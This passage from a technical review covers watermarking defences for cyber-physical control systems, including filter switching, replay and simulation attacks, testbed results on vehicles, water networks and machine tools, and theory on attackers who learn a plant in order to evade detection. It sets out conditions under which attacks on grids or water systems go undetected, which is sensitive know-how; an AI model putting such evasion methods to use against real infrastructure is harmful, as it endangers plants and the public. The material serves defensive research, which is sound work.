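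Ferrari and Teixeira object that adding noise to the control input does not expose this attack. Their objection is compatible with Satchidanandan and Kumar's zero-power theorem, whose performance guarantees cover only stable plants.

A keyed filter does not automatically expose the attack either. The inverse filter in the simple example multiplies a signal of this kind by λ/(λ + θ), but the result still grows by a factor of λ at each step, so with one sensor the attack still looks like natural motion. If a plant with λ = 1.01 has two sensors, with θ = 0.2 and θ = −0.1, the inverse filters multiply the false signals by 0.83 and 1.11, so the two signals no longer fit together as the model requires.

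Teixeira and Ferrari (2018) prove in *Detection of Sensor Data Injection Attacks with Multiplicative Watermarking* that the attack can remain completely invisible only if the inverse filters of all the affected sensors multiply it by the same factor. This condition always holds when every sensor has the same filter or the plant has only one sensor. For these cases they propose resetting the memories of both filters to a common value, which removes the particular mismatch between the memories that complete invisibility requires. The attack then leaves a trace, but the trace fades, so the detector has to detect it soon after the reset.

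*A Unified Attack Detection Strategy for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) combines multiplicative and additive watermarks. In its analysis, the multiplicative watermarks contribute most to detecting attacks that only add a signal, and the additive ones contribute most when an attack also multiplies the readings.

### Making old recordings stale

A fixed filter gives no protection against replay, because an old recording was made with the filter that is still in use. In their paper on replay, Ferrari and Teixeira prove that the residual returns to its recorded, normal-looking values for every possible recording if and only if the old and current filters are the same. In their simulation, the filters changed at 100 and 225 seconds. An attacker recorded from 110 seconds and began the replay at 210, and the detector raised no alarm until the filters changed at 225 seconds.

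The interval between changes therefore limits how long a fresh recording remains usable. If the system cycles through a small set of filters, an old recording can become valid again when its filter returns. After an alarm, the receiver can try the inverse of each filter on the replayed data. The inverse that produces normal residuals shows which filter was active during the recording, and hence roughly when the attacker made it.

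### Keeping both ends synchronised

Both ends must change filters at the same step, choose the same new parameters and start with the same memory. A fixed timetable or a separate channel would achieve this, but Ferrari and Teixeira argue that either would make the scheme less widely applicable and less robust against attackers. They instead put the signal for a change into the readings.

In the simplest protocol, the receiver changes filters whenever a restored reading differs from the previous one by more than a threshold δ. The sensor side has the same information as the receiver, so it can predict the filter changes that natural jumps will cause. To force a change at another time, it alters the transmitted value just enough to make the restored reading jump by more than δ.

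The receiver still needs the true reading. The sensor side therefore makes the apparent jump

δ + Δ²/(1 + |Δ|)

where Δ is the true change since the previous reading. Suppose δ is 0.25 and the reading rises from 1.00 to 1.10. The receiver sees a jump of about 0.259, recognises the signal and uses the excess over 0.25 to work out that the true change was 0.10. If every forced jump were exactly δ, different readings would produce the same message and the receiver could not tell them apart.

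Both ends then take the next parameters from a secret sequence and use the same rule to calculate new filter memories. The general version of the protocol also keeps the altered value as close as possible to an ordinary one, to make the change harder for an eavesdropper to notice.

### What the detection results assume

Ferrari and Teixeira assume that all disturbances and measurement errors stay within known limits. They set the detector's threshold above the largest residual that these could produce, so a system that isn't under attack never causes a false alarm. The user therefore doesn't have to choose a false-alarm rate, as they would with the chi-squared test. But because the threshold has to allow for the worst case, the detector can miss smaller attacks.

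Their main result is that detection is guaranteed if the attack's effect on the residual, after passing through the inverse filter, exceeds roughly twice the worst-case effect of the noise. If neither end changes filters during the attack, detection depends only on the attack's size. A change at either end can add a mismatch between the filters or their memories, so they recommend a protocol that makes a change during an attack likely. Their guarantee is weaker than that of the zero-power theorem, which covers every strategy.

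The results also require that the filters are synchronised before any attack begins, that their parameters, starting values and switching rules remain secret, and that the network delivers every message without loss or error. On a real network, a lost message could put the two filters out of step and look like an attack.

The watermark does not reduce performance in normal operation, but losing synchronisation can also harm the plant, because the controller then acts on distorted readings. Ferrari and Teixeira derive a limit on how much the two filters may differ if the system is to stay stable under a constant mismatch. If the control loop can amplify an error in the readings up to fivefold, the filters may differ by at most 20% at any frequency. Greater differences would make outdated readings easier to detect, so the designer has to balance detection against stability.

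### A secret shared with the sensor

A keyed filter requires the sensor side to hold the key, so a dishonest sensor can put false readings through the correct filter, and the receiver will restore them perfectly. Adding noise to the control input allows for a dishonest sensor, because an honest actuator keeps the secret. Like encryption, a keyed filter would not have stopped Stuxnet, which could have replaced the readings after the inverse filter.

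An eavesdropper on the open network can also collect the altered signal, just as anyone who receives text with a keyed watermark can study it. Zhang, Gallo and Ferrari (2023) warn in *Hybrid Design of Multiplicative Watermarking for Defense Against Malicious Parameter Identification* that an attacker can use such data to work out a filter's parameters, then remove or reproduce the watermark. A fixed filter is especially exposed because it has a limited number of unknown parameters, and each message provides more evidence about them.

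Changing the filter often reduces the evidence about any one filter, but both ends still need a secret way to choose the next one. Gallo and Ferrari (2022), in *Cryptographic switching functions for multiplicative watermarking in cyber-physical systems*, have both ends derive each new set of filter parameters from a shared private key. The calculation uses elliptic curves, mathematical structures that also underlie many methods of exchanging cryptographic keys.

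The unpredictability of Zhang and colleagues' hybrid filters comes instead from random disturbances in the plant. Each filter's memory includes a part that responds to the readings but never affects the transmitted signal, and the current value of that part determines which of several filters comes next. Both ends calculate this value from the same readings, so they stay synchronised. The receiver can determine which filter to use before a message arrives, whereas in the 2021 protocol it first has to restore the reading, check for a jump and, if there was one, calculate the reading again.

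Zhang and colleagues argue that an eavesdropper cannot feasibly reconstruct the exact parameters of these filters, but an attacker may need only an estimate good enough to keep the residual below the threshold. Another practical drawback is that the engineer must recalculate the rule for choosing among the filters whenever the plant's target values change, so that all the filters stay equally likely.

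Zhang's (2023) master's thesis, *Defense Against Malicious Parameter Identification*, also describes a way of coding the transmitted signal. The sensor side turns each set of readings into a larger set of numbers and adds specially constructed noise. The receiver can remove this noise completely, so it can be as large as the designer likes without affecting control. However, Zhang finds the code vulnerable to a known-plaintext attack, in which the attacker has some original readings and their coded versions. This is a serious weakness in a plant whose readings are easy to predict.

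Another response is to assume that the attacker has already learned the old filter. Gallo, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Switching multiplicative watermark design against covert attacks*, consider an attacker who changes the commands and uses a perfect model to subtract the effects from the readings. An earlier paper, *Design of multiplicative watermarking against covert attacks*, found that without watermarks there is no limit to the harm such an attack can do relative to the residual it causes. Gallo and colleagues choose each new set of filters to minimise the worst harm an undetected attack could do. They assume that the attack's energy has a known limit, and acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. The method can also randomise some parameters, so that knowing the old filter does not reveal the new one.

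### Filters or message authentication codes

Ferrari and Teixeira say that authentication schemes with weak cryptographic guarantees inspired their method. They accept that an eavesdropper can recover the readings more easily than from strongly encrypted messages. In return, the filters need less computation and cause less delay. They argue that authenticity usually matters more than confidentiality in a control system, so strong cryptography may be excessive. Zhang adds that sensors often have little computing power, and that running a cryptographic method such as RSA on them would cause considerable delay.

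These arguments are mostly about encryption. Ferrari and Teixeira do not discuss the closest cryptographic alternative, a message authentication code (MAC). With a MAC, the sensor calculates a short tag from the reading, a message counter and a shared key, and sends the tag with the reading. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. An attacker without the key has almost no chance of producing a valid tag for a changed reading, and the counter lets the receiver detect a replayed message.

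A MAC would let the receiver check every message conclusively, without a model of the plant or a threshold for noise. A lost message would not affect the next one, and collecting tags would not help an eavesdropper find the key. Like the filters, a MAC leaves the restored reading unchanged and requires a key and some computation at the sensor. It takes much less computation than RSA, which weakens the objection about delay. Unlike a MAC, the filters add no data to the messages, which could be an advantage on older equipment with fixed message formats. Where a sensor can send a tag, a MAC protects better against tampering on the network. Neither method detects false readings from a sensor that holds the key.

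## Simulations and physical testbeds

The proofs about watermarks assume that the defender knows the plant's equations and its noise. Engineers have tested watermarks where this is only roughly true, on simulated cars and machine tools and on real robots, water tanks and motors in laboratories. In most of these tests, the watermark exposed false readings that ordinary detectors missed. However, the experimenters designed the attacks themselves, and most of the attacks were replays that began at a set time.

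### Simulated cars, wind and changing speed

In a simulation, an experimenter can add a disturbance that is missing from the detector's model. *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (2017) describes a simulated car that keeps to its lane in wind. The test results showed whether an attack was under way only when the test's model included the wind. This was true even though the watermark's random changes to the car's angle had more than 100,000 times the variance of the process noise in the model.

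The usual theory covers systems whose equations stay the same, but a linear model of a car fits only one speed and rate of turning. In *Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (2019), Porter, Hespanhol and colleagues ran the ordinary test on a simulated car whose noise grew with its speed. Over 100 runs without an attack, the test's score rose and fell in the same pattern each time. A single threshold would therefore be too strict on some parts of the route and too lax on others.

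Their solution is to scale each residual by its normal spread at that point on the route:

r̄ₖ = Ωₖ^(−1/2) rₖ

Here Ωₖ is the covariance of an honest residual at step k, and it replaces the single Ω of the ordinary test. After scaling, honest residuals have the same spread along the whole route, so one threshold is enough. Porter, Hespanhol and colleagues prove that, given unlimited time, the scaled tests detect any persistent attack that combines rescaled and simulated readings. In their simulation, they set the threshold to give at most one false alarm per 50 seconds of driving, and the test quickly detected such an attack.

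The defender still has to find Ωₖ. In theory, it can be calculated from the noise at each step, but that noise is hard to estimate. The paper instead recommends driving the route many times without an attack and measuring the spread directly. This works for a shuttle that repeats the same route, but not for a car that goes somewhere new.

In *Detecting Deception Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles via Linear Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking*, Porter, Dey and colleagues (2020) adapted the method to vehicles that take several steps to respond to a command. They compared each residual with the watermark value from the right number of steps earlier, and corrected for the correlation between successive residuals, which had caused occasional outliers in the score.

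They tried the new version in CarSim, a detailed vehicle simulator. The car drove 1,137 metres in about 200 seconds, with a watermark of variance 0.015 on both the throttle and the speed of the steering wheel. They measured the residuals in 200 normal runs and chose a threshold with a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. In 200 further runs, the attacker began replaying an earlier drive after 50 seconds, blending the true and recorded readings over 0.15 seconds to avoid a sudden jump. The score still spiked and then stayed above the threshold. The paper does not measure how much the watermark worsened the driving.

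The simulated sensors were also unrealistically accurate. CarSim's readings contain no noise, so the experimenters added some, but the position noise had a standard deviation of only a tenth of a millimetre. Satellite navigation in a car has errors thousands of times larger, which would make a watermark of the same strength much harder to detect.

Detection also depends on the time between readings. Frequent readings normally improve control, but Yaghooti, Romagnoli and Sinopoli (2021) prove in *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* that frequent readings can ruin detection. In their model, each reading becomes noisier as the interval shrinks. For a chi-squared test on a fixed number of readings, the effect of a replay eventually disappears in that noise. Long intervals also reduce detection because they make control worse, so the best interval lies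 in between. The researchers choose the interval and the watermark's strength together, using a simulated quadrotor drone as their example.

### Laboratory robots and vehicles

Porter, Dey and colleagues repeated their experiment on a real rover, a tenth the size of a car, which drove around a 38.8-metre track at up to 1.8 metres per second. The watermark's changes to the commanded speed and steering angle had standard deviations of about 0.14 metres per second and about 4 degrees. They used 100 normal runs to measure the residuals and again set the false-alarm rate at 0.2%. In 20 attacked runs, the replay began after 15 seconds, and the score continued to exceed the threshold during the attack. The rover's position came from a motion-capture system, which few vehicles have outside a laboratory.

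The most complete figures come from *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (Porter, Joshi and colleagues, 2018). A Segway robot drove down a 16-metre corridor at 0.6 metres per second, using a laser scanner and wheel sensors to find its position. The watermark added to its speed command had a standard deviation of 0.14 metres per second, almost a quarter of the robot's speed. This raised the average position error from 2.6 to 5.1 centimetres. The experimenters considered the increase harmless for following a lane, but a metal-cutting machine could not tolerate it.

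In one attack, a simulation of the robot generated the false readings. Three detectors that didn't use a watermark, the chi-squared test and two that accumulate evidence over time, raised an alarm at no more than 3% of steps during the attack when set to false-alarm rates from 1% to 5%. The watermark test raised one at 95% to 100% of steps, depending on its settings. This fits the theory about simulated plants, but each figure comes from only ten runs.

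The real robot's noise did not follow the theory so closely. With five measurements, the chi-squared distribution gives a threshold of about 15.1 for a false-alarm rate of 1%. On the Segway, the experimenters had to use 21.4, and 15.1 would have caused more than twice as many false alarms. Raising the threshold to tolerate such irregularities makes the test less likely to detect an attack. The simulated readings set off the chi-squared test less often than the real ones did. The paper suggests this was because the simulated noise was Gaussian and the real noise was not.

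Engineers at Texas A&M University tested the original form of dynamic watermarking on laboratory vehicles. In slides titled *Security of Cyberphysical Systems*, Kumar and Xie (2017) describe an attack that shifted a vehicle's reported position by a fixed amount and then continued with simulated readings. The attack passed the total test but failed the noise test. They report that the watermark caused no added loss of performance, unlike on the Segway, so engineers have to measure any loss on each machine.

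### Water tanks and a scaled-down city network

Another Texas A&M experiment used two water tanks, one above the other, and a pump that kept the lower one at a set level. In *Cyber-Security with Dynamic Watermarking for Process Control Systems*, Kim, Ko and Kumar (2019) showed that both replayed and simulated readings made the tanks overflow when there was no watermark. With a watermark, the tests detected both attacks and halted the process. Lower thresholds or shorter windows made detection faster, but in this system every extra false alarm would stop the process.

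The study with the most practical detail is *A Practical Physical Watermarking Approach to Detect Replay Attacks in a CPS* (Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra, 2022). CPS stands for cyber-physical system, a physical process under computer control. The study used WADI, a physical testbed that represents a city's water network on a small scale. WADI supplies six consumer tanks, each with a flow meter and an adjustable inlet valve. The attacker steals water through a leak and hides the theft by replaying normal readings. In an earlier experiment on WADI, a detector without a watermark missed the theft when the attacker replayed all the sensor and valve data the detector used.

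Small changes to WADI's valves had no visible effect on the flow, so Ahmed and colleagues overrode the normal controllers and set each valve to a random opening between 25% and 45%. They chose this range so that the consumers would still receive enough water on average. Below about 20% or above 45%, the flow hardly changed when the valve moved. The valves also had to stay in each position long enough for the flow to settle.

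Their detector uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distributions of two sets of residuals without assuming Gaussian noise. With batches of 10 readings, it detected between 53% and 88% of replayed batches, depending on the consumer. With batches of 250, it detected all of them for five consumers but only 71% for the sixth, which rose to 81% with batches of 500. The paper reports that batches of 250 produced the fewest false alarms, but does not give the rate. The 71% figure is consistent with 24 detections in 34 batches. If the other consumers had a similar number of batches, their true miss rates could be several percent even though the detector missed none in the test.

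The attack was also easier to detect than a replay in a permanently watermarked plant would be, because the attacker had recorded readings from normal operation, before the watermark was added. Ahmed and colleagues left replays of already watermarked readings to future work.

Moving the valves so often uses energy and wears them out. Moving them less often reduces the energy use and wear, but gives an attacker more time to learn the current setting. Ahmed and colleagues think modern equipment can withstand this use, and mention pneumatic valves that last for more than 200 million cycles. Such a valve could move every second for about six years, or every minute for centuries. The method doesn't work on valves that only open or close fully, because they have no intermediate positions to vary.

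### DynaMark, a watermark that adjusts its own strength

The watermarks in these experiments kept the same strength whether or not anything looked suspicious. *DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that changes the strength as the machine runs. The system is for machine-tool controllers, which guide equipment such as milling machines. These controllers are often proprietary, and a machine's response can change during a job.

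DynaMark uses the sizes of the residuals to continually estimate the probability that a replay is under way. At each step, a program uses this estimate and the latest measurements to set the watermark's variance, up to a fixed limit. The program learned to do this by reinforcement learning, trying many choices in simulation and becoming more likely to repeat those that led to a higher reward. The reward falls when the watermark uses more energy or moves the machine off its intended path, and rises when the detector is more confident.

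The first tests used a digital emulator of a Siemens 828D controller, which imitates the real controller's movements in software. The attacker replayed old readings and reversed the sign of every command to the machine. Aftabi and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 0.5% of steps, which means about six false alarms in an honest run of 1,200 steps. They also trained versions of the program with parts of the reward missing:

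| What the reward includes | Watermark energy | Deviation from path | Average steps to first alarm | Steps with an alarm after the attack starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, path and detection | 0.0050 | 0.00048 | 1.0 | 69% |
| Energy only | 0.0004 | 0.00003 | 34 | 5% |
| Detection only | 0.66 | 0.047 | 0 | 99.8% |

When detection was its only goal, the program detected the attack immediately, but it used about 130 times as much watermark energy as the full version and caused about 100 times as much deviation. The full version took about one step longer on average to detect the attack.

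Aftabi and colleagues also tried a simple rule that strengthens the watermark in proportion to the estimated probability of an attack. It was slower or less reliable, because the watermark stayed weak until there was evidence of an attack, and a weak watermark produces little evidence. DynaMark keeps a somewhat stronger watermark in normal operation.

A second simulation modeled a weight on a spring whose stiffness and damping changed with its motion. The noise had more extreme values than Gaussian noise, so the usual formulas for the threshold and the detection probability did not apply, and the experimenters estimated both from simulated data. DynaMark again detected the replay, and it interfered less with normal operation than a fixed watermark of average strength. The paper's stability proof does not cover this case, so the experimenters relied on the limit on the watermark and checked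 that the motion stayed within bounds.

The hardware test used a small stepper motor of the kind found in 3D printers. Its response to a command varied by up to 44% between the four movements in its cycle, so the experimenters fitted a separate linear model to each. They trained the program on an emulator of the motor and ran it on the real one. When a replay began, the estimated probability of an attack reached 1 within five samples. In normal operation, the watermark's strength varied and peaked while the motor was accelerating.

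The experimenters compared DynaMark on the emulator with the method of Liu and colleagues, which learns a linear model and a suitable watermark while the plant runs. With one linear model for the whole cycle, Liu's method produced a very weak watermark, so it almost never raised an alarm during an attack. A fixed watermark calculated from the same model detected attacks more often, but less often as the experimenters allowed a smaller loss of performance. They did not run this comparison on the motor itself.

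DynaMark needs attack-free data from each machine to build the emulator, and it needs to be tuned separately for each process. It was also trained on simulated replay attacks, so its results give little evidence of how it would perform against other kinds of false readings.

*A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* handles nonlinear plants without reinforcement learning. It bounds how far two runs of a plant can differ when their inputs differ, and uses these bounds to analyse both replay detection and performance loss, so an engineer can choose the watermark and controller together. In the paper's simulations, the optimised design improved detection at every noise level, but the method has not yet been tested on hardware.

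### Attacks that nobody scripted

Simulations are good for measuring how often a detector catches a particular attack, because an experimenter can repeat the attack hundreds of times. Their false-alarm rates are less reliable, because the noise is whatever the experimenter programmed. A physical machine also has friction, delays and other unplanned irregularities, so running it without an attack is a better test of the detector's alarm threshold.

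Testing on hardware does not make the attacker more realistic. Aftabi and colleagues changed the motor's firmware so that a command would start the attack, and Porter, Dey and colleagues replayed recordings of earlier runs. None of these attackers watched for alarms and changed tactics. The zero-power theorem covers every strategy, but only for a linear plant with known noise. Because the physical tests tried only a few strategies, there is still little evidence about how well watermarking works against an inventive attacker on a real machine. A better test would let an independent team choose the attack without telling the defenders.

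An alternative is to calculate the most harm any attack could do without causing an alarm. Porter, Joshi and colleagues did this for a small simulated plant by bounding how far false readings could push the defender's estimate of the plant's state. At equal false-alarm rates, the bound for the watermark test was about the same as for detectors without a watermark. The watermark test's bound may exaggerate the danger, because the calculation ignored the test's check for correlation with the secret values. Still, the result gives no evidence that a watermark reduces the harm from an attacker who keeps every score just below the threshold.

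### Progress towards use in working plants

Early use is most likely in electricity grids. A grid operator continually adjusts its generators to keep the frequency steady, and false measurements could lead it to make the wrong adjustments. *An Online Detection Framework for Cyber Attacks on Automatic Generation Control* (2017) points out that the operator could add a watermark to these adjustments by changing its own software, without installing new hardware on the generators.

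Solar power has received the most sustained testing. *Detection of Cyber Attacks in Renewable-rich Microgrids Using Dynamic Watermarking* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested the method on a Texas A&M microgrid testbed supplied entirely by solar power. That year, the US Department of Energy (2020) proposed funding the university to design and test a system for monitoring solar generation on local grids, in a category that excludes demonstrations of commercial readiness. The team later included an engineer from the utility CenterPoint Energy (Xie, 2023, *Secure Monitoring and Control of Solar Power Distribution System Through Dynamic Watermarking*). MIT's project description, *Secure Monitoring and Control of Solar PV Systems through Dynamic Watermarking*, promised real-time deployment in "real-world critical locations".

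The project's published tests were smaller in scale. *Detection of Cyber Attacks in Grid-tied PV Systems Using Dynamic Watermarking* (2022) includes results from an experimental solar installation. *A Robust Method to Secure Multi-Inverter Grid Tied PV* (2023) used a hardware-in-the-loop system, which connects real control equipment to a simulated plant. The system had two inverters, which convert power from solar panels for the grid. *Cyber-Secure and Safe Operation of Solar Photovoltaic Power Distribution Systems* (2024) used a similar system and a 3-kilowatt inverter in a laboratory.

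An article in Power Magazine mentions tests of dynamic watermarking in "field prototypes" as well as in simulations and laboratory models. There appears to be no published report of a watermark in routine use at a working plant.

Short tests can miss problems that would arise in long-term use. Ahmed and colleagues ran their watermark for a few weeks and warn that a production plant may be harsher. They also note that sensor noise can change as devices wear. A threshold that was right at installation could then produce more false alarms, and the operator would have to recalibrate it using data that might already include an attack.

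## What remains when the impersonator can observe and learn

The attackers in the physical tests followed fixed plans. An intruder who spends weeks on a plant's network can study how it behaves before changing anything. Published models of such attackers differ mainly in what the attacker can see and know:

| What the attacker sees or knows | What still holds |
|---|---|
| Sensor readings only | A watermark exposes a replay, because the recording contains an old watermark |
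| Readings, the plant model and the control rule | The zero-power theorem, if the actuators are honest |
| Readings, the plant model and some control inputs | Detection through the inputs that stay secret |
| All readings and inputs, but not the plant model | No guarantee from a watermark; detection depends on how long the attacker has observed |
| All readings and inputs, and the plant model | No detection, unless part of the plant's response is secret |

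Keeping the inputs secret matters more than keeping the model secret. The zero-power theorem still applies to an attacker who knows the model but cannot read the inputs, whereas an attacker who reads all the inputs can eventually learn the model.

### Knowing the watermark and knowing its distribution

When an attacker simulates the plant, the gap between the defender's forecast and the simulation's own forecast follows the same equation as in a replay:

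δₖ₊₁ = Φδₖ + B(eₖ − e′ₖ)

Here eₖ is the current watermark and e′ₖ is the one contained in the false readings. If the attacker knows the current watermark exactly and includes it in the simulation, e′ₖ equals eₖ. The last term then vanishes, δₖ shrinks to zero, and the test flags the attack no more often than it flags an honest sensor. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues warn in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* that an attacker who knows both the input and the plant model can defeat the watermark completely.

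Partial knowledge of the watermark helps the attacker too. In the earlier example with Φ = 0.5, the expected chi-squared statistic per step was 1 for an honest sensor and 1.67 for a replay. A simulation with an independent, invented watermark also gives 1.67, and one with no watermark gives 1.33. If the attacker can estimate the watermark so well that only a fifth of its variance remains unknown, the statistic falls to 1.07. A test that measures only the size of the residuals then needs about 100 times as many readings to detect the attack as it would to detect a replay.

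Knowing the watermark's distribution helps an attacker much less than knowing the exact watermark. The zero-power theorem holds even if the attacker knows the distribution and sees the watermark's effect mixed with process noise. In the theorem's example, the mixture reveals only a fifth of the watermark's variance. The theorem no longer applies if the attacker knows the exact watermark. In the same example, the attacker can then replace the real noise with invented noise, a distortion of power 2, and still get the honest scores of 1 and 1.25.

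The attacker must also be unable to predict the watermark. Real controllers use pseudo-random number generators, which calculate their output from a secret starting value called a seed. If the generator is weak, an insider may be able to work out its secret from past data and predict every later watermark, so Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues recommend a cryptographically secure one. Weerakkody, Ozel and Sinopoli note in *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* that stronger correlation between successive watermark values improves expected detection but also makes the watermark easier to predict. With no limit on the correlation, their optimal Gaussian signal is completely predictable once the attacker knows how it started.

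### Attacks that leave the watermark intact

Some attacks require no knowledge of the watermark. Griffioen, Weerakkody and Sinopoli (2019), in *A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems*, consider an attacker who knows the plant model and can alter both commands and readings. If the attacker removes the effect of the false commands from the genuine readings, the altered readings have the same distribution as in normal operation. They still contain the current watermark because they came from the real plant.

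This result is compatible with the zero-power theorem, which assumes that the actuators apply only the defender's commands. A watermark can show that readings respond to those commands, but it cannot rule out that the plant is also responding to someone else's commands.

The 2019 paper by Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues adds that encryption and message authentication codes do not stop physical interference, such as a change to the environment around a sensor. If an attacker heats a temperature sensor locally, for example, it sends a false reading with a valid code.

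### Watermarks when some inputs are exposed

*Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking* (Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli, 2014) studies an attacker who knows the system and reads some of the control inputs and sensor outputs in real time. Earlier designs had assumed the attacker would not use such access to construct false readings. The paper proposes a watermark and detector for this case, but at least one actuator must still receive inputs the attacker cannot read.

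This requirement rules out some efficient designs, such as rank-one watermarks, which use a single random number to generate the watermark on every actuator. An attacker who knows the control rule and reads one actuator's input can work out that number, and then the watermark on all the others. If an attacker can read some of the inputs, the watermark therefore needs independent randomness on the inputs that remain secret.

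Encryption can keep the inputs secret. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues say that actuators usually have enough computing power for this, and more than sensors have. However, an actuator that can decrypt commands may be easier to compromise, and Satchidanandan and Kumar trusted actuators partly for their simplicity.

Another way to make the input less predictable is to drop some commands at random. In the design by Weerakkody, Ozel and Sinopoli, the actuator receives

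ηₖ(cₖ + eₖ)

where cₖ is the ordinary command, eₖ is a Gaussian watermark, and ηₖ is randomly 0 or 1. When ηₖ is 0, the actuator applies no input at that step. The attacker knows the probabilities but cannot read the inputs, and so does not know which commands were dropped.

To check the readings, the defender runs a simulation driven only by the secret values and multiplies its output by the reported readings. Genuine readings are positively correlated with the simulation. The paper proves that the expected correlation is zero if the false readings are independent of the watermark and the drops. Inventing another watermark and series of drops with the right statistics therefore doesn't help the attacker.

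In one set of simulations, the plant had five state variables, four inputs and two sensors. The defender dropped about 57% of the commands and adjusted the Gaussian watermark so that the total control cost rose by 15%, 45% or 105%. At each cost, the combination detected replays more often than a Gaussian watermark alone with the same false-alarm rate, but took longer on average to do so. The extra delay shrank as the permitted cost increased. If a plant is unstable without control, dropping too many commands makes the control cost infinite.

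The correlation test can also help separate attacks from faults. When the researchers simulated a constant error in some of the sensors, the chi-squared test raised an alarm but the correlation test did not, because the faulty readings still contained the watermark. They suggest treating an alarm from the chi-squared test alone as a probable fault, and alarms from both as a probable attack. That rule would misclassify an attack that leaves the watermark intact. The researchers exclude such attacks by assuming that encryption prevents the attacker from reading the genuine measurements.

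Real networks also lose commands by accident. Weerakkody's 2018 doctoral thesis, *Active Detection for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, examines whether these losses can act as an "environmental watermark" that the defender does not have to create.

### How observation time limits a defender who knows the plant

A watermark alone offers no protection against an attacker who can read every input, but that attacker may still not know how the plant responds. *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues, 2018) examines how long such an attacker must observe the plant before they can simulate it convincingly. An eavesdropper can similarly learn a fixed sensor filter from its output, or study watermarked text to forge it, but here the attacker learns the plant itself.

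Their basic plant has one state variable:

xₖ₊₁ = axₖ + uₖ + wₖ

The defender knows the gain a, which determines how the current state affects the next one. The attacker does not know a, but knows the form of the equation and the noise variance q, and sees every state and input for L steps. After those L steps, the attacker replaces the readings with a simulation that uses â, an estimate of a.

The defender applies the noise test, and the sensor passes if its average square is within a tolerance δ of q (here δ is a fixed number, unrelated to δₖ above). Khojasteh and colleagues prove that during a long attack the average tends to

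q + P(â − a)²

where P is the average square of the false readings, which the proof assumes to be finite. Any watermark is part of uₖ, so the attacker can copy it, and only the error in â gives the simulation away. If P is 1 and δ is 0.1, the attacker passes whenever â is within about 0.32 of the true gain.

The first theorem gives a success rate that an attacker can reach with ordinary least-squares estimation, whatever rule the controller follows. As the test becomes very long, the probability of passing is at least

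1 − 2/(1 + δ/P)^(L/2)

With δ = 0.1 and P = 1, this guarantees the attacker nothing for the first 14 steps, but a success rate of at least 23% after 20 steps, 70% after 40 and 98% after 100. Other estimation methods might do better.

The researchers tested the result in 500 simulated runs with a gain of 1 and a noise variance of 1. An attacker who had observed for eight steps evaded detection more often than one who replayed a 20-step recording. With 400 steps of observation, the attacker's success rate approached 1 as the test grew longer.

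A stricter tolerance makes the attack harder but requires more data. The average of 800 honest readings typically varies by about 0.05, so a tolerance of 0.1 flags about 5% of honest windows. The defender needs 80,000 readings to use a tolerance of 0.01 with the same false-alarm rate. The theorem then guarantees the attacker 98% success after about 960 steps of observation instead of 100, so making the test 100 times as long increases the required observation time only about tenfold.

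The second theorem limits what any learning method can achieve. It assumes that the true gain is equally likely to lie anywhere between −R and R, and that the attacker knows R. The probability of passing a very long test is then at most

(I + 1) / log₂(R/√(δ/P))

I is the mutual information, in bits, between the gain and everything the attacker observed. The denominator measures how much information the attacker needs to estimate the gain accurately enough. The bound therefore falls when the plant reveals less, when the initial uncertainty is greater, or when the test is stricter.

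Khojasteh and colleagues used R = 0.9, δ = 0.1 and P ≈ 0.91 in their numerical comparison. These values make the denominator only 1.44, so the bound on the attacker's chance of success is 69% even if the attacker has observed nothing. A blind guess would succeed about 37% of the time. With δ = 0.001, the denominator rises to 4.76, and an attacker who has learned one bit can succeed at most 42% of the time. The theorem is therefore useful only when the test is strict and the attacker has learned little.

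### A signal that slows learning

Since the attacker learns from the plant's movements, the controller can try to make them less informative. Khojasteh and colleagues bound I by a quantity proportional to

Σ E[(axₖ + uₖ)²] / q

This is the plant's expected predictable movement, squared and added up over the observation period, relative to the noise. The bound requires the controller's inputs to depend on the gain only through the observed states. This restriction is significant because engineers normally use the gain to design a controller.

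The controller can then add what they call a privacy-enhancing signal. It lowers the bound if its accumulated effect on the state, ψₖ, satisfies

E[ψₖ² + 2ψₖ(ax̄ₖ + ūₖ)] < 0

The bars denote the state and input without the signal. The condition requires the signal to partly cancel the predictable movement. One example signal cancels a third of it, which reduces the sum of squares by more than half. In a numerical test, this kind of signal made deception less successful but raised the control cost.

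An independent random watermark does not meet the condition, because on average it adds movement. But in another simulation, Khojasteh and colleagues found that Gaussian noise with 9 or 16 times the variance of the process noise made the attacker less successful after the same observation time. This may be because the noise also makes the false readings larger, which raises P and makes a given error in the gain easier to detect. They warn, however, that strong noise can speed up some learning methods.

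A similar conflict arises in plants with several state variables. An attacker can learn the whole plant only if the inputs move it in enough different ways, which engineers call persistent excitation. Without such inputs, part of the plant's response can stay hidden. But the zero-power theorem applies only if the watermark reaches every direction of the state, and such a watermark also reveals every direction to an attacker who can read it.

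Khojasteh and colleagues proved a version of the first theorem for these larger plants, assuming persistent excitation. In a simulated plant with two state variables, an attacker who had observed for 40 steps did better than one who replayed a 50-step recording. The researchers left open whether the second theorem also extends to larger plants, so they showed what an attacker can achieve there but not what is impossible for an attacker.

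### When the defender has to learn too

Khojasteh and colleagues assume that the defender knows the plant perfectly. Rani and Franceschetti drop this assumption in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their controller has no model of the plant and learns from rewards which action works best in each state. An intermediary first observes the system, then takes control of it and sends the controller simulated states.

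From experience, the controller estimates the total reward that it can expect after taking action u in state x, written Q(x, u). Future rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. After each action, the controller compares its estimate with what happened:

d = Q(x, u) − r − γV(x′)

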